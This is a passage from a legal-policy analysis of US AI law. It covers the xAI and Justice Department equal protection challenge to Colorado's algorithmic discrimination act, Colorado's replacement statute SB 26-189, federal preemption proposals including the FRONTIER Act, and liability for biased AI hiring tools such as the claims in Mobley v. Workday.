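4. Colorado cannot meet that test, so the act is unconstitutional.

A state cannot avoid the Fourteenth Amendment by ordering private companies to discriminate. In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), the Supreme Court overturned the trespass convictions of Black protesters at a store's lunch counter because a city ordinance required restaurants to separate customers by race. The amendment would likewise apply if Colorado's act compelled companies to sort people by race, and the dispute is mainly about whether it did.

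### Did the act penalize statistics alone?

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the federal government argued that the act imposed liability based on "statistics alone". The act's text does not support this reading well. The act covered only "unlawful" impact, and Title VII permits a disparity that the employer can justify. Companies also had a duty of reasonable care, so a careful company would not automatically have been in violation even if an unlawful impact occurred.

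*Ricci v. DeStefano* supports Colorado on this point. Black and Hispanic candidates passed New Haven's promotion exams at about half the rate of white candidates, below the four-fifths threshold. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone was far from enough to show the city would lose a disparate impact lawsuit. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

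In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court set similar limits for housing. A nonprofit had argued that Texas approved too many tax credits for affordable housing in mostly Black neighborhoods and too few in mostly white ones. The Court held, five to four, that the federal Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But it said that plaintiffs must identify a policy that causes the disparity, and that defendants must have room to explain the valid interests behind the policy. It warned that without such limits, organizations might adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

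The Justice Department's argument about incentives is stronger. It pointed out that deployers had to act on the "risk" of unlawful treatment before any court had found a violation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) quotes the department's prediction that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". A cautious employer might well remove a disparity rather than pay for a study to justify it. But disparate impact law has always created this pressure, and the Court responded in *Inclusive Communities* by limiting liability rather than abolishing it.

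Colorado could have strengthened its position with clearer drafting. The act did not define "unlawful" or mention business necessity. It also listed traits, such as limited English proficiency, that many other discrimination laws do not expressly cover. If "unlawful" referred only to those other laws, listing such traits would have had little effect. If the act made new kinds of impact unlawful, it was unclear what defenses a company had.

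### Can a company avoid liability without using race or sex?

The second step in the argument is the weakest, because a company can comply in several ways without treating any applicant differently by race or sex. It can prove that its tool measures ability to do the job and leave the disparity in place. It can also remove a factor that has little to do with the work, or stop using the tool.

A company can also choose between models. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to the Denver operator, and its vendor has two models that predict job performance equally well:

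| | Group A advances | Group B advances | Total | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 300 (30%) | 90 (18%) | 390 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 270 (27%) | 120 (24%) | 390 | 0.89 |

Neither model uses race or sex as an input, and each applies one scoring rule and one cutoff to everyone. If the operator chooses model 2, it does not classify any applicant by race or sex when deciding who advances. The operator needs data on group membership to calculate the ratios, but measuring a disparity does not give any applicant extra points.

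The Justice Department replies that hiring is zero-sum. With model 2, 30 fewer people from group A advance, and the operator chose the model because of that shift. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the same view. Under *Feeney*, a choice made because of its effect on a group can count as intentional discrimination.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it goes further than the Supreme Court has. In *Ricci*, the Court objected to New Haven's decision to throw out results after candidates had studied for the exam and passed it. It also wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In *Inclusive Communities*, it approved of race-neutral tools for encouraging diversity in housing. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school, although Asian American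 students' share of offers had fallen from about 73% to 54%. The policy did not consider individual applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the question remains open in Colorado.

Timing could matter for hiring software because companies can change it at any point. If the Denver operator found the disparity in its yearly review and switched models for future applicants, it would be designing a test in advance. If it canceled job offers based on model 1 and rescored the same people, it would be much closer to what New Haven did.

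Some corrections use race or sex directly, such as lowering the cutoff for one group, which Title VII already forbids. A developer might also give more weight to one racial group's records in the training data. This method is harder to classify because it uses the race of past employees but not of current applicants. The act required none of these methods, so if a company broke the law by choosing one, Colorado had not compelled it to.

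### How strict is the constitutional test?

If the act did compel companies to use race, courts would apply strict scrutiny, and Colorado would have to prove that using race was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) and ruled against race-conscious admissions programs at two universities.

The third step is too broad because strict scrutiny does not apply to every trait in the act. Courts use a somewhat easier test for sex and require only a rational basis when a state distinguishes by age or disability. Even if the argument succeeded on race, Colorado could probably still require the Denver operator to take reasonable care to avoid unlawfully rejecting applicants for being 55.

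If xAI and the Justice Department won the earlier steps, they would have a strong case on the fourth. xAI notes that the act contains no legislative findings. The Supreme Court has held that a general wish to remedy discrimination in society does not justify racial classifications. A government needs specific evidence of the discrimination it aims to correct. California's legislature wrote detailed findings for SB 53, although that law classifies no one and has a much lower risk of an equal protection challenge than Colorado's act.

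Colorado does not need such evidence if the second step fails. A law that requires companies to avoid unlawful discrimination, without making them classify people, only has to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim.

The argument matters beyond Colorado because its first two steps apply to disparate impact law in general. In a separate opinion in *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether disparate impact law is consistent with equal protection, a question the majority left undecided. Barnes & Thornburg warn that a win for the Justice Department could limit what states and federal agencies can require. It could also threaten Illinois's new disparate impact statute and even Title VII's disparate impact provisions, since similar equal protection rules bind the federal government.

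### The exemption for diversity efforts

The claim that Colorado authorized discrimination has more support in the act's text. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded AI used solely for "expanding" a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A company could therefore owe a duty of care under the act for some uses of race but not others. The Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to racial classifications even when they are meant to help disadvantaged groups.

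The seriousness of the problem depends on what "expanding" a pool means. If an employer uses AI to find more colleges at which to advertise a job, more people apply and nobody loses a place. But if it uses AI to admit Black applicants to a training program with 100 places and reject white ones, it is choosing among applicants, which does not obviously expand the pool. A narrow reading would limit the exemption to outreach, but the act did not define "expanding" or expressly rule out the second use.

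The exemption also gave companies less protection than xAI and the Justice Department suggested. It removed certain uses of AI from the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, but an employer that rejected white applicants because of race would still have violated Title VII. xAI claimed that it had to choose between keeping Grok as it was and building an AI meant only to increase diversity, which would have been exempt. Grok could not realistically have qualified for the exemption because it is a general-purpose chatbot.

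If a court found the exemption unconstitutional, it could strike it out and leave the rest of the act in force. The Supreme Court did something similar in 2020, when it removed an unconstitutional exception from a federal ban on robocalls but kept the ban. So although this second equal protection claim was easier to win than the first, it was less likely to invalidate the whole act.

### The First Amendment and vagueness claims

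xAI made two arguments about speech. The first was that Grok's output is expression, and that the duty to prevent discrimination would have forced the company to change it to suit Colorado's views. The second was that the disclosure duties would have made xAI take sides in a public debate about what counts as discrimination and how to reduce it.

The first argument is more convincing for a chatbot that answers questions about history than for one that scores job applicants. A score used to reject someone is part of a hiring decision, and the Supreme Court has long allowed states to forbid discriminatory decisions even when employers carry them out with words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court gave the example of a ban on hiring discrimination that requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". The act also limited a developer's duty to the "intended and contracted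 uses" of a system that makes or substantially affects important decisions. Still, a developer might have had to retrain a general-purpose model to meet that duty, which could have changed the model's answers on other subjects.

The disclosure argument is harder to assess. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can fairly easily require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. xAI argued that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising, and that describing the risk of discrimination involves opinion. Some of the required information, such as the types of training data, seems factual, but a statement about how well a company manages the risk of discrimination involves more judgment. Frontier safety laws also require companies to describe and assess risks, so they could face a similar challenge.

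xAI can take limited encouragement from its lawsuit over a California law on disclosing training data. The trial court refused to block the law while the case continued, and Cooper and colleagues reported in April 2026 that xAI's appeal was pending.

xAI claimed that the act was too vague for a developer to tell what it required. It raised a fair question about the exemption when it asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. "Reasonable care" is less of a problem, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for well over a century. xAI also asked whether a single consumer complaint could trigger its duty to report. Under the act's text it could not, because the duty arose only when a developer's own testing revealed a problem or a deployer sent it a credible report.

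xAI's remaining claims concerned the act's reach outside Colorado. It gave the example of a Colorado resident who visits a clinic in another state that uses Grok. xAI could have been liable there even though neither it nor the clinic had an office in Colorado.

### What the court has decided

No court has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27, 2026, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause in enforcement that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had all requested. He gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties money, and did not assess whether the act was constitutional.

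Under the order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Cooper and colleagues describe this restriction as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order's wording does not limit it to xAI.

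The pause also covers legislation passed in the same session "replacing or amending" the act, so it appears to cover Colorado's new law. As of November 16, the case was still open, and the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no injunction request.

### What replaced the act

Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination laws instead.

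| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
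| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after the decision |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data to produce output, such as a score or ranking, that materially influences an important decision. The technology does not have to learn or infer anything, so a fixed formula in hiring software that deducts ten points for age could be covered, although it may fall outside the definition of AI in Illinois's HB 3773. The bill exempts simple spreadsheets that need human analysis.

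A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant evidence rather than simply accept the tool's output. These rights could help someone the tool rejected because of a wrong employment date. They are much less useful for finding a disparity, since an explanation given to one applicant does not show how many people from each group advanced.

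Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated, or the attorney general considers it impossible to fix.

The new law keeps ordinary anti-discrimination law in force. Complying with SB 26-189 is not a defense to a discrimination claim, and neither is the fact that a machine influenced the decision. The law also states that both developers and deployers may be liable under state anti-discrimination law, with fault divided according to each party's share of responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for.

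Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%, so the employer owes $60,000 and the vendor $40,000. If the vendor were bankrupt, the applicant might not recover the vendor's $40,000, because SB 26-189 does not make each company responsible for the whole amount unless existing law does. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor with more bargaining power cannot shift its share to the employer.

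Colorado removed both the duty and the exemption, which were the main targets of the equal protection claims. xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge the new documentation duties under the First Amendment. But it would be much harder to argue that requiring an employer to tell an applicant which tool it used compels anyone to discriminate.

### The unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the new duties begin. His department published a revised draft on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. It does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

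Businesses want more time to comply. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that companies should have at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objects that this offer would not bind it later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups. EPIC, a privacy organization, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

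The court's order may give companies more time than the department has offered. If the state adopted its rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to request an injunction. If the court then ruled on March 15, the attorney general could not penalize even deliberate violations that occurred before March 30.

The old act's duties may technically have begun on June 30, 2026, because SB 26-189, read literally, does not repeal the act until January 1, 2027, although Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented". This makes little practical difference, because only the attorney general could enforce the duties and the order prevents that.

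The order does not affect claims under other laws. If the Denver operator's software rejects an applicant in January, she can still bring a discrimination claim under Title VII or Colorado's anti-discrimination statute. She may know which tool the operator used, but no Colorado law will have required anyone to test it for bias.

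## Federal preemption and its uneven effect on the two kinds of law

Congress could override the AI laws of every state. Since 2025, President Trump has cut back federal enforcement of disparate impact law and tried to discourage states from regulating AI, while members of Congress have drafted bills that would displace some state AI laws. Anti-discrimination law is fairly well protected from these efforts because Congress wrote Title VII to leave room for state law. Frontier safety law exists only in the states, so if Congress displaced it without replacing it, the country would have no frontier safety law.

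### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, and so do rules that agencies adopt with powers Congress gave them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself cancel a state statute. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to, because Congress had not given the president that power.

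Congress can expressly displace state law by writing a preemption clause into a statute, and courts then decide which state laws the clause covers. Even without a clause, federal law overrides a state law if nobody could obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress or an agency set out to do. In a 1963 case, the Supreme Court illustrated the first kind of conflict with a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on those with less than 8%. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is an example of the second. A driver sued because her car had no airbag, and the Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

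Conflict preemption poses little threat to frontier safety laws for now, since there is no federal frontier safety statute for them to conflict with. The greater threat is an express clause, and the proposed clauses depend on what a state law regulates:

- A law on development regulates how a company builds, tests and releases a model. SB 315 is mainly a law of this kind.
- A law on use regulates what an employer or other deployer does with AI, as New York City's bias audit rule does.
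- A law of general application covers everyone in a field, with or without AI. The general ban on discrimination in the Illinois Human Rights Act is an example.

HB 3773 is harder to place, because it is a law on use inside a statute of general application.

### The April 2025 order on disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give such cases low priority. He also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law preempts state laws that impose this kind of liability.

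The EEOC followed in September 2025, when its leaders told staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The agency still handles disparate treatment, so it could bring another case like the one against iTutorGroup.

The order did not change Title VII, because only Congress can remove disparate impact from the statute. A rejected applicant can still file a charge, get a right-to-sue notice when the EEOC closes it, and go to court within 90 days. But she loses a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records, including the selection rates she needs.

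The order has no effect on SB 315. State civil rights statutes remain in force too, whether they cover all employment decisions or only those made with AI.

### Title VII's savings clause

State civil rights laws survive federal preemption largely because of savings clauses, which are provisions that preserve other laws. Title VII's savings clause, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-7, keeps in force employers' duties under "any present or future law of any State", except a law that purports to "require or permit" something Title VII forbids.

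Title VII overrides state law only in narrow circumstances. In *California Federal Savings & Loan v. Guerra* (1987), a bank argued that Title VII displaced a California law giving women up to four months of leave for disability caused by pregnancy. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress had set a minimum for pregnancy benefits, not a maximum, and that employers could obey both laws by giving comparable leave to other workers. By contrast, a state could not require employers to lower the passing score on an employment test for one racial group, because Title VII forbids it.

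The Justice Department could try to use the exception against Illinois. It argued in the Colorado case that liability for disparate impact compels companies to discriminate, and it could make the same argument about SB 3777, Illinois's new disparate impact statute. That argument would be hard to win under Title VII, which itself imposes disparate impact liability. A constitutional challenge would be a separate matter, since a statute's savings clause cannot protect a state law from the Fourteenth Amendment.

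### How California and Illinois would accept a federal safety standard

California and Illinois both planned for a future federal standard. A developer could choose to follow a federal standard that the state has designated, and the state would then treat the developer as complying with some or all of the state act. Lawyers call this deemed compliance. It differs from preemption because the state decides whether the federal standard is good enough.

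The table compares SB 53, using the copy in AGORA, with the engrossed text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state have to designate a standard? | No, the emergency office "may" do so | Yes, the agency "shall" do so |
| Incident reporting | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Approach to catastrophic risk | Intended to assess, detect or mitigate it | The same, in ways substantially equivalent to the state act |
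| Independent audits | Not necessary | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| What a developer can satisfy this way | The section on incident reporting | The whole act |

Illinois sets stricter conditions than California for accepting a federal standard, but it exempts developers from more of its own requirements when a standard qualifies. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 15 days but no audits. California could accept that standard, though a developer using it would still have to publish a safety framework under SB 53. Illinois could not accept it, because the standard lacks audits and its 15-day deadline is probably not equivalent to the state's 72 hours.

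In both states, the standard can be a guidance document, which developers are normally free to ignore. But a developer that opts into a designated standard and then fails to meet it violates state law. Opting in could therefore let a state attorney general enforce voluntary federal guidance.

No federal document appears to qualify yet, so the Illinois agency has nothing to designate. A June 2026 executive order set up a program that lets developers show models to the government before release. The program is voluntary and concerns security testing, not incident reports, so it would probably not meet either state's conditions.

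SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore displace part of the act for one company without a vote in Congress. The engrossed Illinois text has no such exception.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order could not override state laws itself, but it directed the attorney general to form a task force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflicted with the administration's policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, and states that had them could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for recommendations to Congress on a preemption statute.

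Two other parts of the order were attempts to preempt state laws using existing federal law. One directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The other directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. It is doubtful that either would work, because an FTC policy statement does not bind courts and the FCC's authority over AI developers is far from clear.

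A frontier safety law remains in force under this order, but the task force could challenge it in court. The same is true of a civil rights rule written only for AI, and the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. A general civil rights statute is not a "State AI law" in any ordinary sense, so the order barely affects it. Illinois enacted SB 315 less than seven months after the order, despite the threat of a court challenge.

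### The March 2026 legislative framework

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would have barred states from regulating AI development but let them enforce generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud.

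SB 315 would therefore lose most of its force, while the Illinois Human Rights Act's general ban on discrimination would remain. It is least clear what would happen to a civil rights rule written only for AI. The framework also advised Congress not to let states unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI. A ban on discriminatory software could pass that test, since discrimination is unlawful with or without software. New York City's audit rule is more vulnerable to preemption, because an employer that screens applicants by hand does not have to hire an auditor.

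These were recommendations, so they displaced nothing. Much would depend on how Congress defined an undue burden.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. The draft would have created federal duties much like those in the state safety laws, including safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits.

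In exchange, the draft would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development to include training a model, adjusting it, and "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether it is safe enough to release (quoted in Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The draft exempted laws of general application and laws on what happens after deployment, such as offering or using an AI system.

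This was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from restricting AI systems and automated decision systems as well as models. It would therefore have applied directly to New York City's audit rule.

The June draft would almost certainly have displaced the main duties in SB 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state safety laws, but Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum concluded that it would. Their reading is better because a safety framework largely concerns how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it.

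A general civil rights statute would have been exempt, but a rule written only for AI might or might not have been. The preemption clause covered "any" model and had no compute threshold, so it would have reached a small model trained to score job applicants. Bullock expects that courts would look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about California's ban on selling meat from certain mistreated pigs. Federal law controlled how slaughterhouses operated, and the Supreme Court held that California could not avoid that law by regulating sales instead.

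Under that approach, HB 3773 would probably survive, because an employer can stop using a biased tool, change how it uses the scores or buy a different product. A state rule that made vendors test hiring models for racial bias before selling them would probably be preempted. Bullock goes further and lists Colorado's SB 26-189 among the laws the draft would almost certainly preempt. That seems too strong for the employer's duties to notify applicants and explain decisions, which arise only when someone uses the tool, but more plausible for developers' duties.

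### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause over the next seven weeks and introduced a shorter bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting.

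The bill expressly lets states regulate how deployers use AI, "including via consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal, or privacy laws". States may not use this exception to impose duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. But the bill's ban on state regulation covers only catastrophic risk, so a state could probably still require a vendor to test its hiring model for racial bias. The June draft would probably have prevented that.

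The table shows how each measure would affect the three kinds of state law.

| | Frontier safety law, such as SB 315 | Civil rights statute for all employers | Civil rights rule only for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 order | No effect | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| December 2025 order | Stays in force, but the federal government may sue | Largely unaffected | Stays in force, but the federal government may sue |
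| March 2026 framework | Congress should displace it | Stays in force | Depends on what counts as an undue burden |
| June 2026 draft | Main duties displaced for three years | Stays in force | Survives if it regulates use, probably not if it regulates development |
| FRONTIER Act | Main duties displaced, with no end date | Stays in force | Stays in force |

The FRONTIER Act covers less than the June draft, but its preemption clause does not expire. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill's wording is less clear, because it refers to "new" obligations. A state might argue that duties it enacted before the federal law are not new, or that duties matching the federal ones add nothing. But the bill bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that Congress would mean to include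 existing ones.

Some of SB 315 would probably survive, including its whistleblower protection, which falls outside the three areas. That protection matters because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. States might also be free to go further and forbid the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, since such a ban would limit risk rather than require disclosure, audits or reporting. Developers would argue that the condition on their duties shows Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions altogether.

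The bill would also remove Illinois's framework and audit duties for some companies without replacing them. Its own framework and audit duties apply only to developers that earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that trains a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over that period would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor under Illinois law. The federal bill would not impose these duties and would stop Illinois from imposing them. The company would still have federal duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

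The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so the total could soon exceed the Illinois maximum. But the bill would also give licensed organizations that assess the largest developers near-total immunity from state lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue an assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

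### Where the bills stand

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The June text remained a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act replaced the parts that concern frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on July 23 and lists no further action as of September 9. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

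In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. An override that broad could reach civil rights rules written only for AI, depending on its exceptions.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this change could bring a federal standard but will not end the variety of state laws. President Trump could still veto a bill he considers too strict.

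### The case for one national rule

The sponsors mainly argue for uniformity. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that supporters think consistent national standards are better for innovation, and notes that the June draft would leave states most of their authority over deployment. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it nationwide, so it cannot easily follow a different testing rule in each state, whereas an employer hires people in particular places and already deals with different state employment laws.

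The argument for uniform rules is reasonable for frontier models, but the three state safety laws differ little so far. State rules on AI in hiring vary much more, yet the FRONTIER Act does not preempt them. Uniformity would matter more for frontier models if states began to set conflicting safety standards.

A stronger argument is that the federal government could regulate AI developers better than the states can. Bullock points out that SB 315 gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and that developers will choose and pay their own auditors. He fears that auditors will compete to be the least demanding. Under the June draft, a federal agency would have licensed auditors and set minimum standards. He also notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, whereas federal regulators could have required more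 detail.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 gives any official that power. But these are arguments for a federal law, and Congress could pass one without preempting the states, as it did with Title VII.

### The case for state law

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". This is accurate for frontier safety. Under the draft, a state could not have held developers to a stricter safety standard, whereas under *Guerra* it can give workers more protection than Title VII does. Haworth also said the draft would sacrifice child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That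 overstates the case, because the draft included substantial federal duties and exempted general civil rights laws.

Bullock, who favors a federal safety law, considered the June draft harmful on balance because it would have blocked laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029. AI is improving quickly, and states have found it much easier to legislate than Congress has. If Congress froze state law in 2026 and then failed to update its own, the country could be left with rules designed for weaker models. The draft's three-year limit would have reduced this danger, but the FRONTIER Act has no such limit.

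Narrowing the clause won over some critics. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption went too far, then endorsed the July bill. Others still want changes. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praises the bill but asks Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

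The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so state duties could lapse months before the federal ones took full effect. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal rule takes effect.

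## When one model or company falls under both kinds of law

When a vendor builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, safety law applies to the company that trained the model and anti-discrimination law applies to the employer that uses the tool. It is less clear whether a rejected applicant can also sue the vendor, or even the developer. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, has come closest to settling the question.

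### One model and three companies

Suppose that in March 2028 SB 315 is fully in effect and Congress has not preempted it. A developer in San Francisco earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. A vendor in Sacramento builds a résumé screener on the model, and a warehouse operator in Peoria, Illinois, with 400 employees uses the screener. The screener advances 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 but only 90 of 500 applicants aged 40 or over, an impact ratio of 0.60. One of the rejected applicants is 55, and nobody at the three companies intended to turn older people away.

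| | Duties under safety law | Duties under anti-discrimination law | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish a framework and reports, report incidents, hire an auditor | Not discriminate against its own staff and applicants; duties to the operator's applicants are doubtful | The Attorney General, over safety violations |
| Vendor | None | Probably not discriminate when it screens for the operator | Probably the applicant |
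| Warehouse operator | None | Avoid unjustified discriminatory effects, give notice of AI use | The applicant and the state |

The developer can comply fully with SB 315 while the screener rejects older people, because unfair ranking is not a catastrophic risk. A favorable safety audit would show that the developer followed its safety framework, but that would not help the operator or the vendor in court, because the applicant's claim depends on which candidates advanced and whether the screener measures ability to do the job. SB 315's cumulative clause also preserves the applicant's rights under other laws.

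The vendor may not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the model on old résumés, even though the adjusted model is also above 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the vendor's own training might use a tiny fraction of that. California's definition, in the copy at AGORA, is clearer because it refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use".

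The applicant's best claim against the operator is under the Illinois Human Rights Act. The federal appeals court for Illinois does not let outside applicants bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute, but the state's new disparate impact section will have been in effect since June 2027. The operator would then have to prove business necessity.

A claim against the vendor is harder under Illinois law. HB 3773 amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to forbid "an employer" to use discriminatory AI, and the act's definition of an employer does not mention agents. The act's ban on sexual harassment does mention an "agent of any employer", so the vendor could argue that the legislature names agents when it wants to cover them.

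The applicant might instead call the vendor an employment agency. Illinois defines one as a person who regularly undertakes to "procure, recruit, refer or place employees", and a vendor whose tool passes selected résumés to an employer arguably refers people. The Human Rights Act also forbids aiding and abetting a violation, but the vendor would probably be liable only if it knew that the operator was discriminating.

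If the operator loses, it may want the vendor to pay part of what it owes, but federal discrimination law offers little help. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for sex discrimination had no federal right to make the unions contribute. The operator's best protection is a contract in which the vendor promises to cover such losses.

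### What Derek Mobley claims

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley claims that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer rejected him.

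The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes two of these applications. Hewlett Packard Enterprise turned Mobley down for a job with nearly the same requirements as the contract job he already held there. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person read his application.

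In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He claimed its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, intentionally and through disparate impact. He argued that the tools are trained on biased data, and that some employers use personality tests on which people with depression do worse. He also alleged that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, the games that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday has told the court that one of the tools only connects employers to other companies' AI.

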